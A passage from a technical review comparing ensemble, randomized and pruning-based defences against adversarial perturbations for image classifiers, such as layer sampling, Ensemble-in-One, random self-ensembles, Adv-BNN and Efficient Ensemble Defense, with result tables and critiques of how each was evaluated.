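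$$(y-F)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(y-f_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k-F)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individual sub-models, and the second is their spread around the mean. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the three sub-models give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. This equals the average individual squared error, 0.11, minus the spread, 0.02.

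The identity holds for any set of predictions, including identical ones, so it does not support Lee and colleagues' claim that minimizing its left-hand side guarantees diversity. If all three sub-models give exactly the right output, both the error and the spread are zero. The group loss removes a penalty on disagreement that comes with training each sub-model on its own error, but it does not require the sub-models to disagree once they fit the training data. Lee and colleagues measured somewhat more varied predictions than in three rival defences, but did not determine whether the group loss or the layer sampling was responsible.

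### The sample-count table

Lee and colleagues used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 to test how accuracy depends on the number of samples. In every case, the attacker computes the perturbation on one sub-model. Under layer sampling, the defender then makes predictions with newly drawn sub-models.

| Defence | Stored networks (M) | Sub-models averaged | One-step attack | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
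| Separate networks | 3 | 3 | 50.2% | 53.7% | 46.7% |
| Separate networks | 5 | 5 | 51.1% | 55.2% | 47.6% |
| Layer sampling | 2 | 5 | 64.8% | 70.3% | 91.5% |
| Layer sampling | 2 | 10 | 65.2% | 70.8% | 91.7% |
| Layer sampling | 2 | 15 | 65.1% | 70.9% | 91.7% |

At face value, layer sampling with two stored networks beats five separate networks by about 15 points under PGD, with 60% fewer weights. However, the rows for separate networks vary M, while the rows for layer sampling vary N and keep M at 2. No row shows layer sampling with three or five stored networks, so the table doesn't show what a third copy of each layer would add.

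The number of samples does not explain the 15-point lead either. Raising N from 5 to 15 triples the computation but adds only 0.6 points under PGD, little more than the sampling error of about half a point for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

Part of the explanation may be that layer sampling makes the attacker's task harder. The attacked network supplies a third of the answer in an ensemble of three separate networks and a fifth in an ensemble of five. Under layer sampling, it supplies almost none, although the new sub-models share about half its layers. The separate networks also learn individually, whereas the sampled ones learn through the group loss. Lee and colleagues do not report testing either difference separately.

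The one-step attack lowered the sampled ensemble's accuracy more than ten-step PGD did, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. PGD was stronger on a single unprotected network, where it left an accuracy of 36.4%, compared with 45.4% after one step. The order probably reversed because repeated steps fit a perturbation closely to one sub-model, which makes it less effective against others. The separate ensembles show the same reversal, so the whole table probably measures how well perturbations transfer more than how well each defence withstands an attack designed against it. When the attacker used ten sub-models instead of one, PGD reduced the accuracy of layer sampling to 60.9%.

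All the PGD figures in the table use ε = 0.01 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, which is only about 1.3/255 on the usual scale. The attack also has little room to correct a wrong step, because its ten steps of ε/10 add up to exactly ε. A pixel that starts at its original value therefore reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. When the limit was doubled to about 2.6/255, the accuracy of layer sampling fell from 70.9% to 39.2%. Lee and colleagues did not run PGD on CIFAR-10 with any larger limit.

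Layer sampling improved on a single network in all the other settings tested. With VGG-16, another standard classifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 rose from 54.7% to 78.8%, and with ResNet-50 on photographs of house numbers it rose from 66.0% to 88.4%. Layer sampling also scored higher than ADP under PGD, with 70.9% against 61.7%, but ADP was ahead under the one-step attack, with 70.2% against 65.1%.

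### Ensemble-in-One

Lee and colleagues use the extra sub-models to help produce the answer, whereas Cai and colleagues use them only during training. The DVERGE results showed that a single member of an ensemble becomes more robust when it is trained alongside more networks, but each of those networks must also be stored and trained. Ensemble-in-One forms its additional sub-models by recombining layers and keeps only one sub-model at the end.

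Its basic component is a random gated block, which replaces one convolutional layer with M copies side by side. A gate opens one copy, each with probability 1/M, and the closed copies neither process the image nor receive a gradient. One open copy in every block makes a path, which is a complete sub-model. Training follows these steps:

1. Train the gated network briefly in the ordinary way, with one random path and a batch of unchanged images at each step.
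2. Choose a layer l at random and draw K paths, no two of which have the same open copies throughout the first l layers.
3. Apply DVERGE's feature distillation to each path at layer l, with ten PGD steps and a limit of 0.07.
4. As in DVERGE, compute each path's loss on the images altered for the other K − 1 paths.
5. Add up the gradients from all K paths and update the weights once.
6. At the end of training, draw one path, discard the other copies, and train that path a little further on unchanged images.

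The condition in step 2 prevents a path from being trained only against itself. Two paths with the same open copies up to layer l produce the same output at that layer, so feature distillation would give both the same altered image. With two copies per layer, the condition also requires l to be at least 2, because two copies of the first layer cannot supply three different paths. The published algorithm nevertheless allows l = 1, with no explanation of what happens then. The single update in step 5 is necessary because the paths share layers, so updating one path would alter the others before their own updates were computed.

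Sharing layers also makes the paths' weaknesses overlap more, whereas DVERGE relies on keeping them separate. In a gated network with M = 2, a path shares about half its layers with any given partner, so training the partner to resist the path's weaknesses also changes the path. This may make each path more robust on its own, but it also makes the paths more alike. Cai and colleagues found that attacks transferred between paths far more often than between DVERGE members, which they attribute to the shared weights.

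With M = 2 and K = 3, one path taken from a gated ResNet-20 had a robust accuracy of 51.9% under white-box attack at ε = 0.01 and 64.1% under transfer attack at ε = 0.03. On both tests, this single network scored between full DVERGE ensembles of five and eight members, which is the best result for recombination relative to the number of weights used at inference. Eight paths drawn from the same gated network had almost the same accuracy, so the choice of path hardly mattered.

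The protection is still limited to small perturbations. Under white-box attack at ε = 0.03, one path scored 3.4%, while the eight-member DVERGE ensemble scored 10.7%.

In the 2021 preprint, Cai and colleagues also consider keeping the whole gated network and drawing a new path for every input, which would resemble random layer sampling with N = 1. They think this might help against white-box attacks, but they note that accuracy then fluctuates by one or two points, and they give no robustness results for it.

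### More copies of each layer

Ensemble-in-One is the only one of the layer-by-layer methods for which anyone has reported robustness at more than one value of M. The preprint compares two and three copies of each of the 21 convolutional layers:

| Copies per layer | Paths kept and averaged | Unchanged images | Transfer attack, ε = 0.03 | White-box attack, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 88.5% | 64.1% | 51.9% |
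| 3 | 1 | 88.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 90.3% | 65.9% | 61.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 89.1% | 62.9% | 53.3% |

The third copy raises the number of possible paths from about 2.1 million to about 10.5 billion and increases the number of weights during training by 50%, but robust accuracy fell in all four comparisons, by 2.5 to 8.2 points. With 1,000 test images, the sampling error of a single figure near 50% is about 1.6 points, so the smaller differences could be partly chance. Still, there is no sign in the table that the third copy helps.

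Cai and colleagues suggest that two copies already supply enough paths and that a third leaves each copy undertrained. The arithmetic fits this explanation. When three paths take part in each training step, each copy belongs to an average of 1.5 paths if its layer has two copies but only one if it has three, so adding the third copy reduces each copy's training by a third. Longer training or more paths per step might reverse the result, but Cai and colleagues report no such test. The experiment therefore shows only that a third copy did not justify its extra parameters under a training schedule chosen for two.

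Combining three paths raised accuracy under white-box attack from 51.9% to 61.5% with two copies per layer. It added only 1.8 points under transfer attack, and it triples the number of weights the defender stores.

### More layers with copies

Cai and colleagues also varied the number of gated layers in ResNet-20, starting from the input end and keeping two copies of each gated layer. The column for extra weights follows from the standard ResNet-20 design, which has 16 filters per layer in the first third, 32 in the middle third and 64 in the last.

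| Gated layers | Possible paths | Extra weights in training | Unchanged images | White-box attack, ε = 0.01 | Transfer attack, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | about 5% | 91.2% | 34.1% | 56.6% |
| 14 | 16,384 | about 24% | 88.5% | 41.4% | 58.7% |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | about 100% | 88.5% | 52.4% | 64.1% |

The last row describes the same design as the two-copy network in the previous table, and the half-point difference in white-box accuracy is within sampling error.

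Here robustness does rise with the number of combinations, but far more slowly. Each of the two increases in the number of gated layers multiplied the paths by 128. Gating the middle layers added 7.3 points of white-box accuracy and about 19% to the weights, while gating the last seven added 11.0 points and about 76%. The middle layers therefore gained more accuracy per added weight. A defender who is short of memory during training could gate only the early layers, which also preserves more accuracy on unchanged images.

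However, gating more layers increases the number of paths and also gives the trainer more layers to choose from for feature distillation. With seven gated layers, it can choose only from those seven. Yang and colleagues found that distilling only from the first group of layers in DVERGE ensembles gave slightly higher white-box accuracy than drawing from the whole network, but lower transfer accuracy. Having fewer layers to choose from could therefore explain some of the lower transfer accuracy with seven gated layers, but it is unlikely to explain the lower white-box accuracy.

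Increasing K, the number of paths drawn per training step, to as many as eight also improved transfer accuracy. It lowered accuracy on unchanged images, because each copy of a layer has to suit more paths at once. Cai and colleagues chose three paths because training computation rises with the square of K.

### Adding adversarial training

Cai and colleagues also trained each path on ordinary adversarial examples computed on itself, in addition to the altered images from other paths. Ensemble-in-One was then no better than DVERGE with adversarial training. They suggest limited capacity as the reason, which may also have held back the larger DVERGE ensembles with adversarial training. Ensemble-in-One's advantage is that it gives each path more partners from which to learn varied non-robust features, and this advantage disappears when the network has little capacity to learn them.

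### Differences between the preprint and the conference paper

The 2023 conference version of Ensemble-in-One, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), omits the comparisons of copies and gated layers and the combination with adversarial training. Those results appear only in the preprint. The conference version keeps two copies per layer and three paths per step as defaults, but gates 19 layers of ResNet-20 instead of 21 because it leaves out the two on the skip connections.

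It also contains a new experiment that separates the parts of the method, with transfer attacks at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Unchanged images | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.2% | 0% |
| One network learns from its own altered images | 84.7% | 69.8% |
| The same, inside a gated network | 87.3% | 70.3% |
| Paths learn from one another's altered images | 88.3% | 75.4% |

Training a single network against its own weaknesses provides 69.8 of the 75.4 points of robustness and needs no extra copies. The gated layers alone add half a point of robustness and restore 2.6 points of accuracy on unchanged images. Cai and colleagues compare this effect to dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Learning from other paths adds 5.1 points of robustness. That step needs more than one sub-model, but Cai and colleagues did not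 test whether two or three separately stored networks would have worked equally well as partners.

The final figure of 75.4% is also well above the preprint's 64.1% for a nearly identical perturbation limit, assuming the new table is for ResNet-20, which seems likely from its standard accuracy. One possible cause is that Cai and colleagues shortened the last stage of training, which uses unchanged images, from 40 passes through the data to 5. They report that fewer than ten passes do not reduce robustness. If the longer stage did reduce it, the preprint's comparisons of copies and layers may underestimate how robust each design can be, and the ranking could change.

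The conference version extends the tests to harder image sets. On CIFAR-100, one path scored 51.7% under transfer attack at ε = 8/255, while an ensemble of three DVERGE networks scored 46.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, one path scored 33.7% and the DVERGE ensemble 13.1%. Cai and colleagues then trained three gated networks separately and averaged one path from each. This tripled the stored weights and raised the scores to 54.3% and 35.9%, two to three points above what recombination alone had achieved.

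### Copies, layers and samples in the five designs

The claim that recombined layers can replace extra networks concerns M, L and N together, but each experiment changed only some of them.

| Work | Copies (M) | Switched layers or blocks (L) | Sub-models per prediction (N) | Test under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, block switching | 1 to 9 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, hierarchical switching | 1 to 30, with L = 2 | 1 to 3, with M = 5 | 1 | Yes |
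| Lee and colleagues | 2 | All layers | 5 to 15 | Yes |
| Cai and colleagues, preprint | 2 and 3 | 7 to 21, with M = 2 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| Hurtik and colleagues, ResNet-20 scaling test | 2 | 11 | 2 to 30 | No |

Robustness did not track the number of paths, M^L, in any of these designs. In Ensemble-in-One, it rose when more layers had copies but fell when each layer had a third copy, although both changes multiplied the number of paths. In hierarchical switching, robustness rose with the number of copies, but the number of weights grew just as fast. Lee and colleagues promise exponentially many sub-models for a linear increase in weights, but they never used more than two networks' worth of weights. Testing that promise would require training every copy sufficiently at several values of M and comparing each result with M separately trained networks.

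## Noise, random components and pruning as cheaper sources of sub-models

Recombining layers requires a second copy of at least some of them. A defender can also get many sub-models from roughly one network's weights by adding random noise to the calculation, drawing small components at random, or pruning copies of the network in different ways. Noise layers need no extra trained weights, and another type of normalization layer adds less than 0.1%. Random weights need twice as many parameters as an ordinary network, while a pruned ensemble can have fewer than the network it came from.

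### Noise layers

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, place a noise layer before each convolutional layer. The noise layer adds an independent random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, to every value that passes through. Each new set of random numbers gives a different classifier with the same weights, so the number of sub-models is unlimited. To classify an image, the defender runs the network N times, with new noise each time, and averages the probabilities. Storing 100 separate copies of AlexNet, an early image classifier, would take 24 gigabytes, while a noisy AlexNet would take the same 240 megabytes as an ordinary one.

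For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the noise added at the input has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the usual limit of 8/255 for adversarial perturbations. In the later layers, the standard deviation is 0.1. When Liu and colleagues added noise to a conventionally trained network only at prediction time, accuracy on unchanged images fell to about 20%. They therefore train with noise as well, drawing new noise at every update.

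Training minimizes the average loss of the individual noisy networks, while the defender uses their averaged prediction. Jensen's inequality connects the two. If f_ξ(x)_y is the probability that the network gives to the right class under noise ξ, then

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f_\xi(x)_y\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[-\log f_\xi(x)_y\big].$$

Suppose one draw gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4. Their average loss is 0.51, but the averaged probability, 0.65, has a loss of only 0.43. Training lowers the average loss, which is an upper limit on the loss of the averaged probability. This explains why the averaged classifier stays accurate on unchanged images, but it doesn't explain any robustness to attack.

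For robustness, Liu and colleagues rely on a second argument. If the noise has a small variance σ², the expected loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\ell_\xi] \approx \ell_0 + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where ℓ_0 is the loss without noise and H is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the noise. Training with noise therefore penalizes sharp curvature, and a smoother loss gives the attacker less to exploit. Liu and colleagues equate the extra term with a limit on how fast the loss can change, but that step assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. The noise they use is also not especially small.

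They tested the defence with an untargeted C&W attack, which succeeds if it produces any wrong label, and adapted the attack to the random noise. A constant c sets how much the attacker prioritises success over keeping the perturbation small. At c = 0.03, the noisy VGG-16 with N = 50 classified 86.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 8.9% for an unprotected network. At c = 0.2, accuracy fell to 34.8% and 2.2% respectively. A network trained against PGD was slightly more robust than the noisy one but took about ten times as long to train.

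Random self-ensemble did less well when Lee and colleagues compared it with random layer sampling. On ResNet-50, its robust accuracy under PGD (ε = 0.01 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1) was 45.8%, only 9.4 points above an undefended network. Under C&W it was 91.2%, almost the same as layer sampling. A likely reason for the difference is that C&W stops at a perturbation that barely crosses the boundary between classes, so new noise can easily push the image back, while PGD tends to use the whole perturbation limit and goes further past the boundary.

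### Why averaging more draws stops helping

Liu and colleagues found that averaging 50 draws instead of using one raised accuracy by about 8 points when c was below 0.4, but lowered it when c was above 1. At c = 0.03, the noisy network was 77 points more accurate than the unprotected one, so almost 70 of those points probably came from the noise itself and the rest from averaging.

A simple model gives the same pattern. Suppose there are two classes, and let the margin be the probability of the right class minus that of the wrong one. If the margin in a single draw has mean m and standard deviation s, the average over N independent draws still has mean m, but its standard deviation is

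$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The first ten draws remove 68% of the original standard deviation, and the next forty remove only another 17%. The table shows how often the averaged answer is right if s is 0.2 and the margins are normally distributed.

| Draws averaged (N) | Mean margin of 0.1 | Mean margin of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 10 | 94% | 6% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Averaging moves the prediction toward the one implied by the mean margin m, whether that prediction is right or wrong. A weak attack leaves m positive for most images, so more draws help. When a strong attack makes m negative, a single draw is more likely than an average to be right by chance. Liu and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their result. Once the variance is small, accuracy depends on how many images have a positive mean margin, which further draws cannot change.

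Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on unattacked images levelled off at about ten draws. The best evidence for a similar number under attack comes from networks with random weights.

### Random weights with adversarial training

A Bayesian neural network stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, use a normal distribution with mean μ_i and standard deviation e^{s_i}, and draw each weight as

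$$w_i = \mu_i + e^{s_i} z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Training adjusts both μ_i and s_i, so the defender stores twice as many parameters as an ordinary network has. Each draw of all the weights is one sub-model.

At every training step, the trainer attacks the network with PGD, drawing new weights for each step of the attack. The trainer then draws weights once more and reduces

$$-\log p(y \mid x+\delta,\, w) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{n}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\mu,s}\,\|\,p_0\big),$$

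where n is the number of training images. The second term measures how far the learned distribution q lies from a fixed normal distribution p_0 centred on zero. It grows without limit as any standard deviation approaches zero, which stops training from simply switching off the randomness. The factor α, between 0 and 1, controls its strength.

Random weights made the network more robust only when combined with adversarial training. With both, the VGG network on CIFAR-10 had 45.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.035 (about 9/255), compared with 31.1% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. Both classified about 80% of unchanged images correctly. On a 143-class subset of ImageNet, the accuracies under attack at ε = 0.01 were 39.3% and 23.0%. Liu and colleagues also varied the number of draws per prediction on this subset, and accuracy levelled off at 10 to 20 draws both with and without an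 attack.

Their PGD attack sampled the weights once per step, so each step followed a noisy gradient. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over several samples before each step and repeated the test on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. He also retuned the ordinary adversarially trained network.

| Network | Unchanged images | One draw per step, ε = 0.035 | Averaged gradient, ε = 0.035 | Averaged gradient, ε = 0.07 |
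|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 53.9% | 30.6% | same attack | 10.8%, same attack |
| Bayesian, original training | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Bayesian, trained with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The ordinary network has no randomness to average over, so a single attack is enough for it throughout. Averaging the attack over the original Bayesian network's randomness removed that network's seven-point lead. Training with the better attack left a lead of 0.6 to 2.6 points, which Zimmermann thinks may reflect the choice of settings. For this lead, the Bayesian network needed twice the parameters and, in his tests, forty passes per image. Problems in the published code kept him from testing the larger gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so it is unclear whether they would survive the same attack. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for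 Classification Methods* (2021) observes that randomized defences typically lack theoretical guarantees, so attacks like Zimmermann's are the main check on them.

### Random normalization layers

A normalization layer subtracts a mean from the values passing through the network, divides them by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Batch normalization uses a mean and standard deviation recorded during training. Group normalization calculates them from the current image, separately for each group of channels.

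Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, put several types of normalization in every normalization layer and pick one at random per layer for each prediction. With n types and L layers, there are n^L combinations. ResNet-18 has 20 such layers, so four types would give about 1.1 trillion combinations. Each type needs 9,600 parameters for its scales and shifts, in a network of about 11.2 million.

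The idea came from a transfer experiment. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained networks with different normalization types on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with seven-step PGD. Robust accuracy was about 50% against perturbations computed on the network itself, but mostly around 70% against those computed on a network with another normalization type. But Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations are also somewhat less effective when transferred between independently trained networks of the same design, so different normalization may account for only part of the 20-point gap. The combinations in the finished defence also share all their convolutional weights, which makes them more alike than separate networks.

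Dong and colleagues support the design with the upper bound on transfer used in *TRS*. They show that, if the learned scales and standard deviations are equal, group normalization gives smaller gradients and a smoother loss than a grouped form of batch normalization, and that smaller groups strengthen the effect. They also found that normalization types from the same family have more similar gradients, so they mix the two families. Reducing the upper bound makes transfer less likely in principle, but the actual transfer rate can be well below the bound for either type.

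Training also uses two random combinations. The trainer computes a PGD perturbation on one and updates the weights using the other. Compared with ordinary adversarial training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy by 8.5 points under 20-step PGD and by 2.5 points on unchanged images. The gain under PGD is large for so few parameters, but PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack. The attacker that Dong and colleagues describe also computes the perturbation on one combination, while the defender uses another. The two combinations overlap, as in random layer sampling, and with four types they share a quarter of their normalization layers on average. Zimmermann's result suggests that an attacker who averages over many combinations might remove much of the gain.

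### Random filters

In *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters*, Dong and Xu (2023) replace some of a layer's filters, the small grids of weights that the layer slides across the image, with random ones. In a layer with N_f filters, the first N_r have weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/r², where r is the filter's width, and the rest are trained. The defender redraws the random filters for each prediction, so the number of sub-models is again unlimited. Random filters need no training or storage, so the network has slightly fewer trained weights than an ordinary one.

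Random filters can be useful because, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random linear projection into enough dimensions approximately preserves the distances between points. Dong and Xu prove a similar result for a layer that mixes random and trained filters. It gives a minimum N_r for the layer to approximately preserve, with high probability, the inner product of two inputs, which measures their similarity. This minimum rises with the size of the trained weights, so Dong and Xu add a penalty to keep those weights small. The proof assumes the layer's inputs follow a normal distribution, which is only roughly true in a trained network.

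More random filters make the gradient less useful to the attacker but also make the network harder to train, so Dong and Xu use only as many as the theorem appears to require. Their adversarial training draws one set of random filters, runs ten PGD steps on it with ε = 8/255, and then draws another set before updating the trained weights. They report better robustness than earlier defences with networks ranging from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and they describe AutoAttack as one of the most important tests. All the gains are for adversarially trained networks, so they do not show that random filters would protect a conventionally trained one.

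### Pruning one network into a pool

Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least, and sparsity is the share removed. Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, prune a single adversarially trained network in several ways and combine the results, a method they call Efficient Ensemble Defense (EED). They rank the weights by four different scores:

- the size of the weight
- its estimated effect on later layers
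- the curvature of the loss with respect to it
- the learned scale in its batch normalization layer

These scores remove different weights, so each pruned network may keep information that the others have lost.

Jung and Song also vary the training data used for pruning. They divide it into four subsets and make three selections, each combining one shared subset with one of the other three. Using four scores with each selection produces a pool of 12 sub-models. For a final ensemble with 80% sparsity, they prune each sub-model to 95%, which leaves about 0.56 million of ResNet-18's 11.2 million weights. The ensemble can have 2.2 million weights in total, enough for about four sub-models of this size, so the pool of 12 is a set of candidates and the final ensemble is probably much smaller.

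Twelve candidates form 4,083 possible teams of two or more. To choose among them, Jung and Song calculate

$$\mathrm{RD} = 1 - \frac{p_{\text{two}}}{p_{\text{one}}}, \qquad p_{\text{one}} = \sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{i}{S}\,p_i, \qquad p_{\text{two}} = \sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{i(i-1)}{S(S-1)}\,p_i,$$

where S is the size of the team. The score compares the chance that two randomly chosen members both fail under attack with the chance that one does. For this to work, p_i has to be the probability that exactly i members fail. Jung and Song describe it as the failure probability of the i-th member, but then renumbering the members would change the score.

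Suppose exactly one member of a team of four fails on 20% of attacked images, all four fail on another 20%, and none fails on the rest. Then p_one is 0.25, p_two is 0.20, and the score is 0.2. If instead exactly two fail on half of the images and none fails on the other half, p_one is still 0.25, but p_two drops to 0.083 and the score rises to 0.67.

Jung and Song look for the smallest team whose score reaches 0.7, which is a demanding threshold. If members fail independently, p_two is the square of p_one and the score is 1 − p_one, so a team whose members each fail on half the attacked images would score only 0.5. Such a team could reach 0.7 only if its members failed together less often than chance. Jung and Song define failure as a successful attack, and the scores depend heavily on the strength of that attack.

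The selected sub-models then train together on a loss that includes DVERGE's diversity term, a penalty for confident mistakes, and a penalty for using too many weights. At 80% sparsity, the ensemble had a robust accuracy of 48.1% under AutoAttack. This fell to 36.4% without the penalty for mistakes and 28.9% with neither penalty. The best single network pruned to the same sparsity had 45.4%, so the ensemble did worse than one pruned network when trained without the penalty for mistakes. Replacing DVERGE's term with ADP's or GAL's lowered the ensemble's accuracy much less, to 46.9% and 47.5% respectively.

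### Stopping before every sub-model has run

EED does not run every selected sub-model on every image. It adds them one at a time and averages the predictions so far. After step t, it calculates a stopping probability q_t from two quantities: how much the average changed when the latest sub-model joined, and how confident the average now is. It then stops at

$$z_x = \arg\max_t \; q_t \prod_{i=1}^{t-1}(1-q_i).$$

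The expression is the probability of stopping at step t. With stopping probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the values are 0.30, 0.42 and 0.14. The largest is at step two, so the image needs two sub-models. The third does not need to run, because only 0.28 of the probability remains after step two and no later value can exceed 0.42.

Neither the paper nor its supplement specifies whether the attacks took the early-stopping rule into account. An attack that computes gradients on the whole ensemble targets a different classifier from the one that makes the predictions. At 80% sparsity, early stopping hardly changed accuracy under AutoAttack (48.13%, compared with 48.11% when every sub-model ran). At 50% sparsity, it raised robust accuracy from 50.76% to 52.35%. Jung and Song think larger ensembles have more conflicts between sub-models, which early stopping avoids. But an attack that ignored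 the stopping rule could produce the same gain, so 50.76% is the safer figure.

### Robustness, sparsity and pool size

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. The third column gives the best result among seven methods that produce one pruned network.

| Sparsity | Weights | Best single pruned network | EED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original network) | 11.2 million | 48.02% | none |
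| 50% | 5.6 million | 48.45% | 52.35% |
| 70% | 3.4 million | 46.03% | 49.16% |
| 80% | 2.2 million | 45.36% | 48.13% |
| 90% | 1.1 million | 46.49% | 46.85% |
| 95% | 0.6 million | 46.10% | 45.69% |

EED matched the original network while using a fifth of its weights and running 1.86 times as fast. Its lead over a single pruned network shrank from 3.9 points at 50% sparsity to 0.4 at 90%, and at 95% it fell behind. Jung and Song attribute this to a loss of diversity when each sub-model has very few weights left. The parameter count covers only the finished ensemble. Training requires pruning and fine-tuning all 12 candidates first, and Jung and Song list this computation as a limitation.

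The number of candidates also matters. Jung and Song varied the number of data subsets, which determines the pool size and the share of data used to prune each sub-model.

| Candidates | Data per sub-model | AutoAttack, 50% sparsity | AutoAttack, 80% sparsity | AutoAttack, 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 42.9% |
| 8 | 67% | 46.9% | 46.6% | 46.9% |
| 12 | 50% | 52.4% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
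| 16 | 40% | 52.8% | 47.9% | 46.7% |
| 20 | 33% | 51.9% | 46.7% | 44.3% |

Robustness rises up to 12 or 16 candidates and then falls, probably because each candidate gets a smaller share of the data, as Jung and Song suggest. The experiment therefore cannot show how a larger pool would perform if each member had enough data. The final number of weights is the same within each column, so a wider choice of candidates can improve an ensemble without making it larger, at least up to a point.

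Some of the published figures are inconsistent. At 50% sparsity, one table gives 86.15% accuracy on unchanged images and 56.09% under PGD, while another gives 88.07% and 57.83%. On the house-number dataset, the EED accuracies at 50% and 80% sparsity are identical to two decimal places in all five tests, which suggests a copying error. The AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 agree across the tables, but given the inconsistencies elsewhere, differences of a point or two deserve little weight.

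Results on other networks also suggest that EED is more useful for saving weights than for gaining robustness. With VGG-16 at 80% sparsity, it scored 47.5% under AutoAttack, about one percentage point below the original network. With ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity, it scored 26.8% on CIFAR-100 and 26.9% on ImageNet, between one and two points below the original networks but with a tenth of their weights.

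Jung and Song also adversarially trained the starting network with TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on unchanged images against robustness. This raised the original ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 51.5% without adding any weights. Pruning that network into an ensemble using EED with 80% sparsity also gave 51.5%, so pruning preserved the 3.5-point gain but did not add to it.

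## The view that the parameters belong in one adversarially trained network

Jung and Song's results with TRADES suggest that a defender could skip the ensemble, train one network adversarially and use any spare parameters to make it larger.

### How well adversarial training has held up

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack and records any lower accuracy that a stronger attack has produced. On its CIFAR-10 list, with ε = 8/255, a network from Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 44.04%, less than two points below the 45.8% they measured with 20-step PGD in 2017. Four other defences on the list, all published in 2019 or 2020, score between 0% and 1.35%.

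For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the AutoAttack score and the lowest known score differ by less than 0.2 points. The gap has been larger for networks with added components. One version of MeanSparse, a defence that modifies a network after training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. Another entry, which adds a differential-equation block, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker also used perturbations computed on the original network. Under these stronger attacks, each scored lower than the network it was built on.

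### Why robustness takes capacity

An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the correct side of a boundary, while a classifier that is robust under an ℓ∞ limit has to put a whole box of nearby images there. Mądry and colleagues point out that a straight line that separates a set of points may cut through the boxes around them, so the robust boundary has to bend more and the network needs more capacity to represent it.

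They tested this on handwritten digits by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network, starting with two filters in the first layer and four in the second. Under adversarial training with PGD, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks reached a lower loss on attacked images. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, chance level for ten digits, to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) estimates these parameter counts from the published graph.

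Such a threshold is a strong argument against dividing a small number of parameters among several networks. With 400,000 parameters, a defender could train one digit classifier above the threshold or four below it. Separate members also have to learn many of the same basic features, while a single network can learn them once and use the remaining weights to refine its decision boundary. But the threshold depends on the task and the design. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and ensembles of three adversarially trained ResNet-20s reached 48% on CIFAR-10, so their members were large enough to learn.

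### Robust accuracy at different sizes

Two sets of entries on RobustBench show how network size affects robustness on CIFAR-10 when the training recipe is held roughly constant. The first set comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which adds 1 million synthetic images to the training data, and the second from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), which adds 100 million. WideResNet-28-10 is a residual network with 28 layers, each ten times the basic width. Parameter counts are based on the standard designs.

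| Network | Parameters | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 415 million | 64.58% | none listed |

Every larger network is more robust, but the gains shrink. In the first series, doubling the parameters adds an average of 2.4 points between the first two networks, 1.2 between the next two and 0.6 between the last two. The first two networks also differ in design, so size may not explain all of the gain between them.

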